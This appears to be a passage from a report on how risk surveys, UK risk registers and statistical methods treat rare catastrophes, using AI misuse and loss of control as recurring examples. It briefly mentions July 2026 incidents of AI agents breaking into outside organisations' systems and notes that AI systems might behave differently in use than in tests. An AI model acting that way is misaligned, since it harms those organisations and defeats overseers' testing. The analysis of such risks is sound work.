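In the first UN survey, in 2024, 41% of respondents with an opinion expected a new pandemic to do widespread harm between 2025 and 2031, and another 27% expected it between 2032 and 2039. If the 2026 respondents held similar views, many of them rated a new pandemic as less important while still expecting one within their working lives.

### How AI climbed the rankings

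AI rose in four of the surveys, but by very different amounts:

- In the Forum's survey of August and September 2025, it rose from 6th to 5th over ten years. It also entered the top ten of risks most likely to cause a global crisis in the coming year.
- In the *Allianz Risk Barometer* of January 2026, it rose from 10th to 2nd.
- In the UN's survey of February to April 2026, AI and other frontier technologies rose from 17th to 12th for importance.
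- In AXA's survey, which ran from 14 May to 24 June 2026, it rose from 4th to 1st among experts and from 7th to 2nd among the public.

All of these people answered before the July 2026 news that AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computer systems, so those incidents can't explain the rise. Memory of an AI catastrophe can't explain it either, because none had happened.

This is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that people neglect dangers without a precedent, because much of what respondents had in mind probably did have precedents. Allianz's respondents were thinking about risks to companies, which for AI include operational failures, legal liability and damage to reputation. Ipsos attributes the rise among AXA's experts to the speed at which AI is transforming economies and societies and to uncertainty about its effects. AXA's category also includes "big data",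 so people who worry about privacy may choose it. The UN's category combines AI with other new technologies, but the UN lists cybersecurity and the concentration of power in technology companies separately.

The Forum's broad definition of AI risk raises the same difficulty. Its report covers AI's possible effects on labour markets and societies as well as on global security. Unemployment, biased decisions and lawsuits can do serious harm, but they are not catastrophic misuse or loss of control. AI could therefore come first in every ranking even if no respondent had considered either of those risks.

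In another of the Forum's questions, which bears more directly on catastrophe, respondents chose one of five labels for the outlook in each category of risk, from "calm", with a negligible risk of global catastrophes, to "stormy", with catastrophic risks looming. For technology, the Forum reports that 32% chose one of the two most reassuring labels for the next two years and 18% did so for the next ten. The rest chose labels that imply at least a "moderate risk of global catastrophes".

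Many of the people whose answers placed AI 30th over a two-year horizon do not seem to have considered technology harmless over that period. It is hard to tell how worried they were, because "moderate" is vague, the same label also mentions "some instability", and technology includes cyberattacks and disinformation. Still, the answers suggest that AI's low rank reflects greater concern about other risks more than confidence that technology is safe.

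Doubts about preparedness may also have helped AI climb the rankings. Among AXA's experts who ranked AI among their top risks, 54% considered it rapidly emerging and only 9% (3% in Europe) thought public authorities were well prepared for it. The UN's respondents ranked AI and frontier technologies 24th of 28 risks for the readiness of international institutions, according to Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026). A lack of safeguards is a sound reason to rate a danger as more severe, even if no such disaster has happened.

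### What a change of rank can hide

A risk can fall in rank while its score rises, because its rank also depends on how other risks score. Of the 33 risks in the World Economic Forum's survey, 22 rank lower on the ten-year list than on the two-year list. Yet the Forum found that respondents expected only one risk, geoeconomic confrontation, to become less severe, and expected the vast majority to get worse. Societal polarization drops from 3rd to 9th although its severity score does not fall, so a reader who saw only the ranks might wrongly conclude that respondents expect polarization to ease.

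Scores sometimes fall along with ranks. In the Forum's survey, every environmental risk scored lower for severity over the next two years than it had the year before, and most also fell in rank. The Forum rightly describes this as an absolute shift away from concern about the environment. In the ten-year ranking, though, environmental risks still took the top three places.

When many risks have similar scores, a small change in score can also cause a large change in rank. In the UN's 2024 survey, climate change inaction came first with 37.2 points and a space-based event last with 23.4, but the risks from 11th to 19th place all scored between 32.3 and 30.8. If every other score had stayed the same, biorisks could have dropped from 11th to 19th by losing less than two points, and AI could have climbed from 17th to 12th by gaining little more than one. The score changes in 2026 may have been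 larger, but the ranks alone don't show whether they were.

Risks also change rank for no obvious reason. Crime and illicit economic activity fell 14 places in the Forum's ten-year ranking in one year, more than biorisks or AI moved in the UN's ranking in two years. An analyst should check how far an average risk moves between editions before explaining why AI has moved five places.

Press coverage adds to the confusion by mixing up different rankings from the same survey. In the UN's 2026 survey, major war ranked 4th for importance, where climate change inaction came first, and 5th for imminence, or how soon respondents expect it. Yet a headline on allAfrica said the world feared major war more than any other risk. Xinhua makes clear that war's much-quoted rise of 16 places was in imminence. War rose only six places in importance.

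### Telling recency from sound updating

A rise in concern after a disaster need not be a recency effect, because the disaster is also evidence of the risk. A simple count with invented figures shows how much an estimate might reasonably change. Suppose an expert knows of two pandemics as deadly as covid-19 in the 100 years before 2020 and puts the yearly chance of another at 2 in 100, or 2%. Counting covid-19 raises the estimate to 3 in 101, or about 3.0%. If no other such pandemic occurs by the end of 2025, the estimate falls to 3 in 106, or about 2.8%.

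The expert's estimate rises by almost half, then stays close to its new level. A recency effect would produce a larger rise followed by a fall back towards the old level. More generally, an analyst can look for four signs of sound updating:

- The change is about as large as the new evidence justifies.
- It lasts until there is evidence in the other direction.
- It affects the right period. A temporary crisis should mostly change the two-year answers, while new knowledge about a lasting danger should change the ten-year answers too.
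- It appears in the scores, not just in the ranks.

Natural catastrophes fell in the rankings of the 2026 *Allianz Risk Barometer*, and Allianz links the fall to a quieter hurricane season. The number of storms varies greatly from year to year, so one quiet season is weak evidence about the next. If it changed respondents' minds, this was a recency effect. But natural catastrophes had ranked 3rd the year before, and AI's jump from 10th to 2nd pushed every risk previously ranked 2nd to 9th down a place, unless that risk overtook another. Natural catastrophes could therefore have lost one place even if the quiet season had not influenced respondents.

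The high rankings of pandemics in 2020 and early 2021 are poor evidence of bias. Covid-19 was killing people around the world, so respondents were right to consider a pandemic likely and severe. Part of the later fall was also reasonable, because vaccines and immunity had made covid-19 less dangerous. A lower rating of the risk over the next two years could reflect that.

The fall between the UN's two surveys is harder to justify. The worst of covid-19 was over by 2024, so its end cannot explain much of the later fall. In the simple count above, two more years without a pandemic would lower the yearly estimate from 2.9% to 2.8%. Yet pandemics and biorisks fell more in importance than any other risk on the list. This looks more like fading attention than learning, which is consistent with the UN's own comment about attention.

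There are other possible explanations. The two surveys had different respondents, and some of those who answered in 2026 may have thought governments had improved their pandemic plans. The UN could check the second explanation, since it also asks how prepared international institutions are. If respondents rated pandemics as less important but did not rate preparedness higher, better planning would not be the reason.

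AI fits the recency explanation less well. Recent events should raise concern most about the near future, but the Forum's respondents ranked AI far higher over ten years than over two. No single disaster before the surveys could have caused a sudden jump, either. Instead, more people were using AI at work and reading about it, and its abilities were growing.

Some of what moves these rankings is evidence about future harm, and some is only publicity. Experts learn something about what criminals could do with AI when they see it complete tasks that AI systems failed a year earlier, but not when they merely read the word "AI" more often. A jump from 10th to 2nd in one year could reflect either influence, and rankings alone can't show which. A survey organiser could separate the two by asking respondents what changed their minds, or by giving a random half of them a summary of recent safety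 tests before they answer.

The Forum's next few reports should provide a better test. If the Forum kept to its usual timetable, it collected answers for the first of them in August and September 2026, shortly after the July incidents. Those incidents were real evidence as well as vivid news, so whether a rise in AI's two-year severity score lasts will be more informative than an immediate rise.

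One result in the Forum's 2026 report seems to conflict with the memory explanation. Respondents under 30 ranked biological, chemical or nuclear weapons and hazards 10th among ten-year risks, while respondents overall ranked them 20th. People under 30 were born after the Cold War and after a cult's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo underground. If personal memory were decisive, older respondents should have worried more. This is only weak evidence, because the under-30 group had just 139 members and their concern may have had many causes.

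### How well rankings anticipate events

Respondents ranked infectious diseases only 10th for impact, and outside the top ten for likelihood, weeks before covid-19 began to spread around the world. Critics of these surveys often cite this ranking, which is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the list as a forecast, but it does not show that the respondents were wrong about the evidence available in 2019. A pandemic with a 2% yearly chance has about an 18% chance of happening at least once in ten years, so an expert could reasonably consider many other risks more likely.

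The Forum's January 2022 list of the top ten risks over the next two years did not include war between states, and Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. The next year's list put a cost-of-living crisis first, after prices had already been rising quickly for more than a year. In both years, the near-term ranking reflected existing worries better than it predicted coming events.

Rankings over longer horizons may be more accurate. The World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) reports that geoeconomic confrontation ranked 9th on the ten-year lists of 2022 and 2023 and now tops the two-year list. This could be a sign of foresight, but the United States and China had been raising tariffs on each other's goods since 2018, so respondents only had to expect an existing conflict to get worse. It is also easy to find one success on a long list after the fact.

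A fair assessment must count the hits and misses for every risk, which is almost impossible with rankings because no event can show that a risk deserved to be 5th rather than 12th. The UN stresses that its rankings "measure perceptions of risk" and, like the Forum, does not present its report as a prediction.

The UN's question about timing comes closer to being scorable. In 2026, 36% of respondents expected a large-scale war to affect a significant share of humanity within a year. If none has by the spring of 2027, those respondents will have been wrong. But 36% is the share of respondents who expected such a war, not the probability they gave it.

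In response to the same question in 2024, 42% of respondents said they expected AI and frontier technologies to do widespread harm between 2025 and 2031. That was the largest share to choose those years for any risk, although AI and frontier technologies ranked only 17th for importance. The UN could check this expectation in 2032, but only if it decides beforehand what would count as "a significant negative impact" and how many people make up "a substantial portion of humanity". Otherwise analysts could disagree about whether the respondents were right, with one citing job losses and another the absence of a catastrophe.

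## Government risk registers and the reasonable worst case

A national risk register is a government's list of the emergencies the country should prepare for, with scores for the likelihood and harm of each. Officials describe a particular event under each heading and score that event, whereas respondents to opinion rankings decide for themselves what a heading such as "infectious diseases" covers. This makes register scores easier to interpret, but they depend heavily on which events the officials choose.

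The United Kingdom has a classified National Security Risk Assessment and a public version of it, the National Risk Register. The UK Government published the latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on 14 July 2026. It contains 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

### How officials score a risk

According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, each risk belongs to a department or other public body, which is responsible for scoring it. Officials first write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event after excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then judge how likely this scenario is and how much harm it would do. Panels of specialists from government, industry, universities, charities and local bodies review the risks, partly to guard against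 groupthink.

| Likelihood score | Chance that the scenario happens within the period |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% |
| 3 | 1% to 5% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

Impact scores run from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic) and reflect the most severe consequences across seven areas, including human welfare, essential services and the economy. The government plots every risk on a chart of likelihood against impact. A pandemic scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, which puts it among the most serious risks.

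The pandemic's likelihood score can be checked against the historical record. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, officials told the new health secretary in 2018 that an influenza pandemic had a 3% chance of starting in any given year, because there had been three in the 20th century. That amounts to about 14% over five years, well inside the band for a score of 4.

The chart obscures large differences among rarer and larger disasters. Chances of 0.1% and 0.001% both score 1 for likelihood, and death tolls of 100,000 and 10 million both score 5 for impact. Two risks in the same square of the chart could therefore differ in expected harm by a factor of 10,000.

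The time horizon also affects the score. Officials estimate the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over five years but of malicious acts over only two, because they think malicious threats change faster. Suppose an accident and a cyberattack each have a 2% chance of happening in any given year. The accident has a 9.6% chance over five years and scores 4, while the attack has a 4% chance over two years and scores 3. If AI misuse and loss of control were both in the register, officials would presumably treat only misuse as malicious, so the same score would mean a different yearly risk for each.

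### Which scenarios qualify

In guidance for the 2019 assessment (published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2024), officials asked departments for a "challenging yet plausible" scenario based on suitable background information, such as intelligence reports, accurate datasets and historical precedent. They wanted to avoid comparing the best case for one risk with the worst case for another.

Scenarios also had to meet a minimum probability. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry reports that the 2014 and 2016 assessments excluded anything with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years. In 2019 the cut-off was 1 in 100,000 over one to two years.

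An AI catastrophe could easily meet such a low threshold. Even a sceptic's estimate of a 0.1% chance within five years would be 20 times the 2014 cut-off, and the specialists surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave far higher figures, though for the whole world and assuming no new safeguards. The requirement for background information is probably the greater obstacle. A department can support a flood scenario with rainfall records, but for loss of control it would have to rely on test results, small incidents and arguments about how AI systems might behave.

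### The new disease that was expected to kill 200 people

Before covid-19, the UK assessments had two scenarios for human infectious disease: pandemic influenza and a new disease other than influenza. The Inquiry found an enormous difference between the death tolls assumed in the two scenarios.

| Assessment | Deaths from pandemic influenza | Deaths from a new disease other than influenza |
|---|---|---|
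| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

The health department had based the new-disease scenario solely on SARS, a coronavirus disease that killed fewer than 800 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. Officials listed the hazard because SARS had shown that a new coronavirus could emerge. But they also used SARS to estimate the size of the next outbreak, which limited how severe the scenario could be.

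In a House of Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, 2023), Lord Arbuthnot, who had chaired a committee on risk planning, put the number of deaths since then at about 211,000. That is more than a thousand times the 2019 figure.

The advice officials had at the time is stronger evidence against their estimate than the later death toll. In 2013 an expert committee on dangerous pathogens described an outbreak of this kind as "likely" and "probable", but warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact any further. The department still settled on a scenario with a low death toll, and officials left the committee's uncertainty out of the register entry.

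The two scenarios also rested on inconsistent assumptions. Officials assumed that contact tracing would control the new disease but left countermeasures out of the influenza scenario because their effect was hard to predict. They were therefore comparing a controlled outbreak with a largely uncontrolled one, although the worst-case method was supposed to make risks comparable.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that two earlier coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS, had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable, and that leaving one out of the risk assessments was a "fundamental error". It disagreed with several witnesses who had called covid-19 a "black swan", a catastrophe that nobody could have foreseen.

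The Inquiry had the benefit of hindsight, but it accepted that influenza was and still is the greatest pandemic threat. The UK's assumed toll for influenza was almost four times Lord Arbuthnot's figure for covid-19, so it had not underestimated pandemics in general. Its mistake was to treat influenza as representative of every pandemic. Because plans for influenza assumed mass illness, the government gave too little thought to large-scale testing, tracing and isolation.

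An example with invented figures shows how much the choice of scenario can matter. Suppose a new disease has a 10% chance of causing an outbreak with 200 deaths and a separate 1% chance of causing one with 100,000. The expected harm is 20 deaths from the small outbreak and 1,000 from the large one. If officials choose the small outbreak as their worst case, they leave out 98% of the expected deaths, even if they score that outbreak perfectly.

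A department could easily repeat this mistake with AI. If it based its loss-of-control scenario on the worst incident so far, the entry would describe a limited breach that engineers soon contained. The score might be accurate for that scenario, but nobody would have assessed the chance of a catastrophe.

### What the critics proposed and what changed

In the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), Lord Arbuthnot's committee concluded that covid-19 had exposed a deficient and inflexible system. According to the UK Parliament's *Pandemic has exposed UK is vulnerable to variety of extreme risks*, the committee criticised the government for assessing risks centrally and with too little openness, and urged it to prepare for scenarios the country had never experienced. PreventionWeb's *Preparing for extreme risks* summarises the main proposal as a move from forecasting separate risks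 towards general resilience.

Governments can build general resilience without guessing the cause of the next emergency. A hospital with a backup generator can keep working whether a storm, a criminal or a faulty AI system cuts off the power. But preparations for one cause don't always suit another, as the influenza plans showed. A government that wants to be able to find and shut down a runaway AI system has to consider that danger specifically.

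The Royal Academy of Engineering carried out the first external review of the assessment in 2021 and made 13 recommendations, according to its *Academy comments on government response to COVID inquiry module*. One was to write a range of scenarios for each risk. Another was to stop treating likelihood as the main basis for setting priorities, because it is hard to assess with confidence, and to rely more on impact and preparedness.

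The UK Covid-19 Inquiry agreed that likelihood should count for less. This makes sense if officials can't tell whether a danger deserves a likelihood score of 1 or 2, because such an uncertain choice should not decide whether the country prepares. But if likelihood counted for nothing, any imaginable disaster would justify spending if it was bad enough. Officials still need rough probabilities, and they should show how uncertain those probabilities are.

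The government agreed with the "spirit" of the Lords report in the UK Government's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022). It has since made several changes:

- The 2022 assessment had broader scenarios for pandemics and new diseases.
- The public register now looks five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards. It had previously covered only the next two years, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review*.
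- Since 2025 the government has been able to update individual risks whenever the evidence changes, as the BCI's *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025) explains.

Officials still use single reasonable worst-case scenarios in the 2026 register, although the Inquiry recommended in 2024 that the government stop relying on them. The pandemic entry assumes that half the population falls ill, and the UK Government adds in its guide that the true share could be higher or lower. That warning is useful, but a hospital cannot learn from it how much worse than the scenario a pandemic might be.

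### How AI appears in the UK's registers

AI first appeared in the public register in 2023, according to Tech Monitor. The government now classes it as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. The register's main entries cover acute risks, which are sudden events that require an emergency response.

The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers AI and 25 other chronic risks, including climate change and disinformation. It does not score their likelihood or impact, because the government considers such scores less useful for slow and widespread problems. This is reasonable for biased decisions or job losses caused by AI, but an AI catastrophe could be as sudden as a terrorist attack. Without scores, readers cannot compare the two on a chart of likelihood and impact.

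The AI entry prominently features misuse, including fraud, disinformation, child sexual abuse material, cyberattacks and the possible use of advanced AI to design biological weapons. It also says that AI could advance faster than safety measures, but it does not name loss of control.

The register also covers AI as a factor in other risks. Departments must show how AI and other chronic risks could make acute events worse. The UK Government's guide gives the example of cyberattacks, which AI can make faster and easier for less skilled attackers to carry out. Defence Online (2026) also describes AI as accelerating the spread and sophistication of these attacks. The seven risks added in 2026 include a cyberattack on water infrastructure and interference in democracy, but none is an AI catastrophe in its own right.

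Treating AI as an aggravating factor works fairly well for misuse, because emergency services may not need to know whether criminals used AI to shut down a hospital network. But the scores may not reflect AI's contribution. If AI doubled the chance of a serious attack from 6% to 12%, the likelihood score would stay at 4. Loss of control is harder to include, since it need not involve a criminal or hostile state and may not fit under any existing heading.

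In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Dan Jarvis replied that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had a separate AI risk register that did include such scenarios. Jarvis gave no scores for them, so his answer does not show how officials rate them against a pandemic or a national power cut.

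### Switzerland and the United States

Switzerland's national risk analysis describes each hazard at three levels of intensity: considerable, major and extreme. This resembles the range of scenarios that the Royal Academy of Engineering wanted, and it makes readers less likely to mistake a past outbreak for the worst possible one. But the Swiss risk chart shows only the middle level, so anyone who reads just the chart will miss the extreme scenarios.

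The United States assesses the largest dangers separately. A 2022 law requires the government to assess global catastrophic risks, including deliberate and accidental threats from emerging technologies. The research organisation RAND published an assessment in 2024 that covers AI alongside nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. A separate assessment keeps floods from drawing attention away from AI, but it also makes it easier for officials who plan for ordinary emergencies to ignore the results.

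### Should a register include speculative scenarios?

Officials have good reasons to keep a register short. Katharine Hammond, who ran the unit responsible for the UK assessment before covid-19, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the government could not reasonably plan for everything and that her unit did not realistically have the capacity for multiple pandemic scenarios. In her view, the system worked by building useful capabilities and adapting them quickly in an emergency. People can also imagine an unlimited number of disasters, and planning for improbable ones leaves less time for likelier ones such as floods.

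Scores for speculative scenarios are also almost impossible to check, since years without a catastrophe are weak evidence. Plotting a guess on the chart could make it look as reliable as a flood estimate based on long records, and departments that wanted more money would have an incentive to exaggerate their risks.

Leaving a danger out still involves a guess, because in practice planners treat a missing scenario as one that needs no preparation, as they did with a coronavirus pandemic. Oliver Letwin, a former minister responsible for resilience, told the Inquiry that the focus on likelihood was a mistake because very unlikely events can still have huge impacts. He also accepted that no amount of planning would prevent every surprise.

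The UK's 2026 register already scores at least one event without precedent, a nuclear miscalculation between countries other than the UK and its allies. No country has ever started a nuclear war by mistake, but officials evidently consider the evidence about weapons, warning systems and near misses good enough for a rough score. Lack of precedent is therefore not a sufficient reason to leave out loss of control of AI, though officials could still argue that the evidence on it is weaker.

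The objection about cost is more serious, but it applies mainly to detailed planning. A department could write a short entry for catastrophic AI misuse and another for loss of control, give each a range of likelihoods, and state what evidence would change that range. It could decide separately how much to spend on preparations. Even a range as wide as 0.01% to 5% over five years would be more useful to planners than no entry, because they would know that officials had considered the danger and could not rule it out.

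## Estimating the probability of an event that has never happened

Officials who want to fill in such a range could start with the historical record, but it contains no AI catastrophes, so dividing the number of events by the number of years gives a probability of zero. Quigley and Revie (2011), in *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*, note that traditional statistical procedures all give this answer when an event has not happened yet. A probability of zero is hard to take literally, since people insure a new car even though they have never had an accident in it.

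### What an empty record rules out

An empty record is good evidence against high probabilities. Suppose that an event has the same probability p every year, whatever happened in earlier years. The chance of n years without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 60%, four quiet years in a row would have a chance of less than 3%, so after four such years we can be fairly confident that p is lower than that. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would have given the empty record a chance of less than 5%. The highest value they cannot reject is the one for which

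(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the 95% upper bound on the rate of an event that has not occurred in a small medical trial. In one example, up to 31% of patients who take the cancer drug cisplatin lose some hearing permanently, and researchers want to know whether an additional treatment protects them. If seven patients receive the treatment and none loses hearing, the researchers can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 28%. That is only slightly lower than 31%, so the treatment may have achieved very little. Carter and Woolson also warn researchers not to conclude that a treatment is harmless because a few patients had no side effects.

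For long records, the upper bound is approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. If 300 patients take a drug and none has a stroke, the upper bound is about 3/300, or 1%. The approximation is poor for very short records. For four years it gives 75%, while the exact formula gives 53%.

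An upper bound is easy to mistake for an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, explains that regulators use the rule of three to assign frequencies to side effects that appeared only after the trials, and that these frequencies can be higher than the true ones. A risk register could have the same problem. If officials entered upper bounds for dangers with short records and ordinary averages for dangers with long ones, the newest dangers would rank highest simply because they were new.

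### Choosing a single estimate

To get a single estimate from an empty record, an analyst needs a prior, which states how plausible each value of p was before the record began. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated all values between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After n years without an event, his method gives a probability for the next year of

1/(n + 2).

This is the same as adding two imaginary years to the record, one with an event and one without. The British statistician Harold Jeffreys later proposed a prior that favours values close to 0 or 1. It amounts to adding half an event and half a non-event, and gives

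0.5/(n + 1).

Both priors are meant to express ignorance, yet for long records Laplace's estimate is almost twice Jeffreys's. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, found that estimates for events that have never been observed depend heavily on which supposedly neutral prior the analyst chooses.

Laplace knew that his formula suited only people with no other information. He used it to calculate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow from 5,000 years of sunrises, but added that anyone who understands why the sun rises should be far more confident. Experts on AI also know more than the number of years without a catastrophe, so an estimate based only on that record leaves out most of their knowledge.

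### Two start dates for AI

A record of AI could reasonably begin in November 2022, about four years ago, when the chatbot ChatGPT was released to the public. It could also begin in 1946, when the US Army presented ENIAC, one of the first general-purpose electronic computers, to the public. No AI catastrophe has happened since either date.

| Method | Four event-free years | Eighty event-free years |
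|---|---|---|
| 95% upper bound for the yearly probability | 53% | 3.7% |
| Laplace's estimate for next year | 17% | 1.2% |
| Jeffreys's estimate for next year | 10% | 0.6% |

Laplace's method gives a 50% chance of a catastrophe in the next five years if the record starts in 2022 and about 6% if it starts in 1946, even though the facts about AI are the same. The start date matters far more than the choice between Laplace and Jeffreys, and an analyst who wanted a frightening or reassuring figure could get it by choosing the date.

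A good argument against the earlier date is that the computers of the 1950s could not have caused an AI catastrophe, so including those years is like counting people who never took a drug when estimating its side effects. But the later date leaves such a short record that the prior largely determines the result. Laplace's formula gives a 17% chance of happening in the next year to any event that has not happened in four years, however implausible.

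When engineers have no failures on record for a component, they can borrow data from similar equipment. *Zero failure data* (Atwood and Vaurio, 2014) reports that this often gives more accurate results than a neutral prior. Engineers can check whether two pumps have the same design and do the same work, but it is much harder to say what an AI catastrophe resembles. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) lists some of the reference classes that people have tried, such as animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. It argues that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

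They acknowledge that no event has a single correct reference class, so the difference is one of degree. They quote Philip Tetlock on the possibility in 2015 that Greece would leave the euro. No country had left before, but a forecaster could look at failed negotiations, countries that had withdrawn from international agreements, or forced currency conversions. AI misuse resembles the Greek case more than loss of control does, because analysts can at least study past terrorist attacks and cybercrime.

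Even with a perfect choice of reference class, the formulas assume that the yearly probability stays the same. Suppose instead that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.1% in the first year and doubles every year. The first six years then have a 94% chance of passing without one. The average risk in those years is about 1%, but it is 6.4% in the seventh year and almost 26% in the ninth. An analyst who looked only at the six years without a catastrophe could not detect the increase.

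The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, makes a similar point about deaths caused by AI so far. If there were enough deaths to plot a trend, it would probably suggest a tiny chance of extinction, but it would be based on current AI, while people worry about future systems. The record could also overstate the future risk, if safeguards improve faster than the systems become dangerous.

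### Disasters that leave nobody to record them

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that the historical record makes potentially fatal disasters look rarer than they are, because a disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to study the record. If an asteroid had killed everyone in the Middle Ages, for example, no historian would now be counting asteroid impacts.

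In the simplest model used by Ćirković and colleagues, a disaster has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it if it does. Among 1,000 planets like Earth, the disaster would strike 500, and people would survive on 50 of those. Including the 500 planets that escaped it, 550 would still have inhabitants, but only 50 of these, or 9%, would have the disaster in their past. The true chance of the disaster was 5.5 times as high. If it always killed everyone, no surviving population would find such a disaster in its past, however likely it had been. The researchers conclude that we should have no confidence in historical estimates of the probability of such events.

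They expect this bias to affect estimates for asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nearby exploding stars, to the extent that these rely on traces found on Earth. Astronomers can reduce the bias by looking elsewhere. For example, they can count exploding stars in other galaxies, because they would see those whether or not such an explosion had ever nearly wiped out life here.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, objects that survival is evidence of safety. Suppose 1,000 planets each face a 50% chance of extinction in every period, and another 1,000 each face a 1% chance. After ten periods, about one of the dangerous planets and 904 of the safer ones still have inhabitants. People who don't know which kind of planet they live on should be almost certain that it is a safer one, even though none of them could have found an extinction in their own past.

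Thomas argues that two effects cancel out when humanity can survive some of the disasters. People's long survival suggests that disasters are rare, but survivors have probably seen fewer disasters than the true rate would normally produce. A long record therefore points to a true rate close to the observed one. Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history from a safe distance. She could have found everyone on Earth dead, so survivorship gives her no reason to distrust the record. People on Earth know the same facts about past disasters, and Thomas sees no reason for them to reach a different estimate.

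This seems the stronger position, but it has not ended the dispute. In the example with 2,000 planets, both kinds of planet exist. If instead the whole universe is either dangerous or safe, and so large that somebody would survive somewhere in either case, philosophers disagree about whether people can learn anything from their own survival. Thomas thinks they can, and expects part of the argument to be controversial.

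Survivorship bias hardly matters for most questions about AI. A disaster that killed a million people would leave more than eight billion to record it. In the model of Ćirković and colleagues, correcting for the bias changes the estimate by at most about 1% if humanity has a 99% chance of surviving the disaster. Only estimates of extinction, or something close to it, could need a large correction, and a record of four or even eighty years is too short to estimate those risks precisely anyway.

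### When the calculation may be wrong

Scientists sometimes calculate a probability from theory instead of a record. Such results can be extremely low. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. They write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, which gives

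P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

The first term is the calculated risk multiplied by the chance that the argument is sound. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of a flaw.

Imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A careful reader thinks that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw in the report, and a 1% chance of a catastrophe if there is one. For this reader,

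P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001,

or about one in 100,000. This is 10,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the report had calculated one in a trillion, the reader's answer would be practically the same.

Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers that gives some evidence of how often arguments are flawed. It estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The true rate of serious flaws is probably higher, since many flawed papers are never retracted. The risk of disaster if an argument is flawed is much harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it is for the disasters they discuss.

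Serious errors happen even when people know that lives are at stake. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. It reached 15 megatons because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

The main example in *Probing the Improbable* is the safety of particle colliders. Before a collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, physicists calculated a chance of less than two in a billion per year that it would create a form of matter capable of destroying the Earth. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far greater than the calculated risk.

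Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom later objected that the argument ignored survivorship. Ord and colleagues treat this as a real flaw that experts missed for five years while the collider was running. But if Thomas is right about survivorship, the objection was itself mistaken. Either way, capable scientists made an error in an argument about the end of the world, and the formula is meant to account for the possibility of such errors.

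Doubts about an argument can raise or lower the estimated risk, depending on the original estimate. A calculated risk of one in a billion has almost no room to go lower, so doubts can raise it far more than lower it. With a moderate estimate such as 10%, a small chance of error makes little difference in either direction. An argument that a catastrophe is 99.9% certain should become less convincing once its author allows for mistakes.

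In debates about AI, the formula is therefore most useful against extreme confidence. An engineer might argue that loss of control is impossible because staff can always cut the power. Someone who thinks this argument is 95% likely to be sound, and that catastrophe has a 10% chance if it isn't, should put the risk at 0.5%. The formula doesn't supply the 10%, which is still a guess.

A second argument can reduce the remaining risk considerably if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. A safety study of the Large Hadron Collider took this approach, arguing first that any black holes the collider made would evaporate, and then giving further reasons why they would be harmless even if they did not. But independence is easy to overestimate. Two arguments that an AI system is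 safe may both assume that it behaves the same way in use as in tests, and both would fail if it did not.

Taken too far, this reasoning could seem to forbid any action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so a disaster is just as likely if the person holds on to the pencil. By contrast, people can describe mechanisms for catastrophic misuse and loss of control, though they disagree about how plausible these are.

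### Should governments use these probabilities?

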